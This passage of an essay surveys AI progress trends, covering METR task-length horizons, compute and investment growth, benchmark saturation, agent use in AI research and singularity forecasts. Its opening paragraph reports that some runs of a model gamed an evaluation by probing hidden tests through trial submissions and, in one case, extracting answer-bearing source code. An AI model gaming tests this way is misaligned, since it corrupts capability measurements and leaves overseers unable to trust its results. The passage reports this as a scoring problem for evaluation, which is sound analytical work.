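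Cheating makes the longest tasks even harder to score. Some runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used trial submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case the model extracted source code that contained information about the answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about nineteen months of progress at 129 days per doubling. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

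Forecasts made before the results came in are a better test, and two recent ones look too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had reached half of that by February, and if the figure doubled every 129 days from then on, it would be about 70 hours by the end of the year.

A separate group measures how long a task AI models can complete without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the group puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end of that range is ahead of the forecast. However, this is one model's result, so it could be either a single jump or the start of faster growth. GPT-6 Astra also solves so many of the group's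 tasks that the tasks can barely measure its limit.

### Computing power, spending and cost

AI computing capacity is growing fast, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold.

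| Capacity added each quarter | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About sixfold | 4.6 months |
| Since 2024 | About 2.5-fold | 9 months |

There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That record jumps whenever a new building opens, so it is a poor measure of changes in the growth rate.

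Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022, and should invest roughly double the 2025 amount in 2026, so the doubling time is falling from about 28 months to 12. This is the clearest acceleration in any of these series, but it cannot last, since five or six more yearly doublings would use up the entire output of the United States. Wachter and Wachter add that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match the investment. The spending therefore reflects the firms' beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

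Computing has been getting cheaper for much longer. Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, halving about every eleven months. Individual chips may have improved more slowly in the last decade of that period, but he thought cloud computing and better software had made up for it. Kurzweil's figures for the years since 2005 imply that the cost has halved about every sixteen months. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that the fall has slowed, although Nordhaus and Kurzweil may have measured computing differently.

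### Why test scores cannot show unlimited growth

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, according to Latent Space. Even a much more capable model could gain at most 2.4 percentage points on the first test and 0.1 on the second.

A hypothetical test has 100 problems, of difficulty 1 to 100, and a model solves every problem up to its own level of ability. If its ability starts at 10 and doubles every year, it scores 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 100 every year after that. If its ability instead goes to infinity in the fifth year, its scores from then on are the same. The score has to follow something like an S-curve whatever the ability does, so the steep middle part is not evidence of a singularity, nor is the levelling off evidence that AI has reached a ceiling.

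METR's task lengths have no upper limit in principle, because a task can always be longer. But METR has to write the longer tasks and find people to spend days or weeks on them, and the models have improved faster than it has been able to do this.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

All these series could grow exponentially for years without any feedback loop, because companies keep spending more. An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up its own development. OpenAI published one of the few relevant figures in September 2026. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Staff were also running more experiments and giving the agents more complex tasks.

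This figure measures how long the agents run, not how much they achieve. An agent that spends a day on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that finds an improvement. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI's effective research workforce would be 4.1 times the size of its staff. If it were worth a tenth as much, the multiple would be only 1.3. OpenAI's report also says that the company had more computing power by then, which would have raised the number of experiments anyway, and that people still direct the work and delay it at some points. Even a good measure of the extra labour would leave the returns ratio unknown. A doubling time also can't be calculated from a single reading, so it would be useful to have the same figure every few months.

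The evidence about what kind of research AI can now do is much clearer. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce a finite-time singularity when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The result does not cover fluids with no outside force. Li and colleagues note that the proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem as apparently settled. Many of the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October also have Lean versions, but the maintainers caution that some of those without one could have problems.

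The Navier–Stokes problem was one of the best known in mathematics, so it is no longer reasonable to claim that AI can do only routine research. That removes one of the main doubts about Good's argument, which requires machines that can do original intellectual work at the highest level. But AI research may not speed up as much as mathematics, because a computer can check a proof in Lean without any new experiment, while testing a new training method can take weeks on thousands of chips. In a full feedback loop, AI would also have to direct the work, which people at OpenAI still do.

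### What fast progress means for the sceptics

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours, and the forecast was set higher in case progress had sped up. It gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, so the 70 hours that METR's recent trend implies would be well above the expected range.

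Forecasts can be too low even when progress is not accelerating. Suppose forecasters expected task lengths to keep doubling every 196 days, as they had on average since 2019, but they actually doubled steadily every 131 days. Over 18 months, the forecasters would have predicted a sevenfold increase and seen an eighteenfold one. The two forecasts of task length that look too low are also a very small sample.

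So little of this is visible in world output partly because the AI industry is still small by comparison. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest technology firms should invest about $760 billion in 2026, or about 0.6 per cent of world output. An industry of that size can grow very fast for several years before it changes the total much. The absence of a clear effect in national accounts is therefore weak evidence against an acceleration in the 2030s, but good evidence that no economic singularity is under way now.

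Some people dismiss the singularity because they think the old growth curves are unreliable, and others because they expect AI to progress slowly. Recent AI measurements are a serious problem for the second group. Anyone who expected far less progress by now should consider fast progress in the next few years more likely, and should have less trust in the method behind their original forecast.

The first group has no such reason to reconsider, because neither METR's series, which begins in 2019, nor a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations makes Kremer's population figure for 5000 BCE more reliable. On the smooth version of Roodman's curve, an explosion in 2047 requires world output to grow by almost 9 per cent this year, nearly three times what the IMF expects. If AI did raise growth to that level in the 2030s, the curve would still have been wrong about the years before, and the growth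 record would look more like one of Hanson's step changes.
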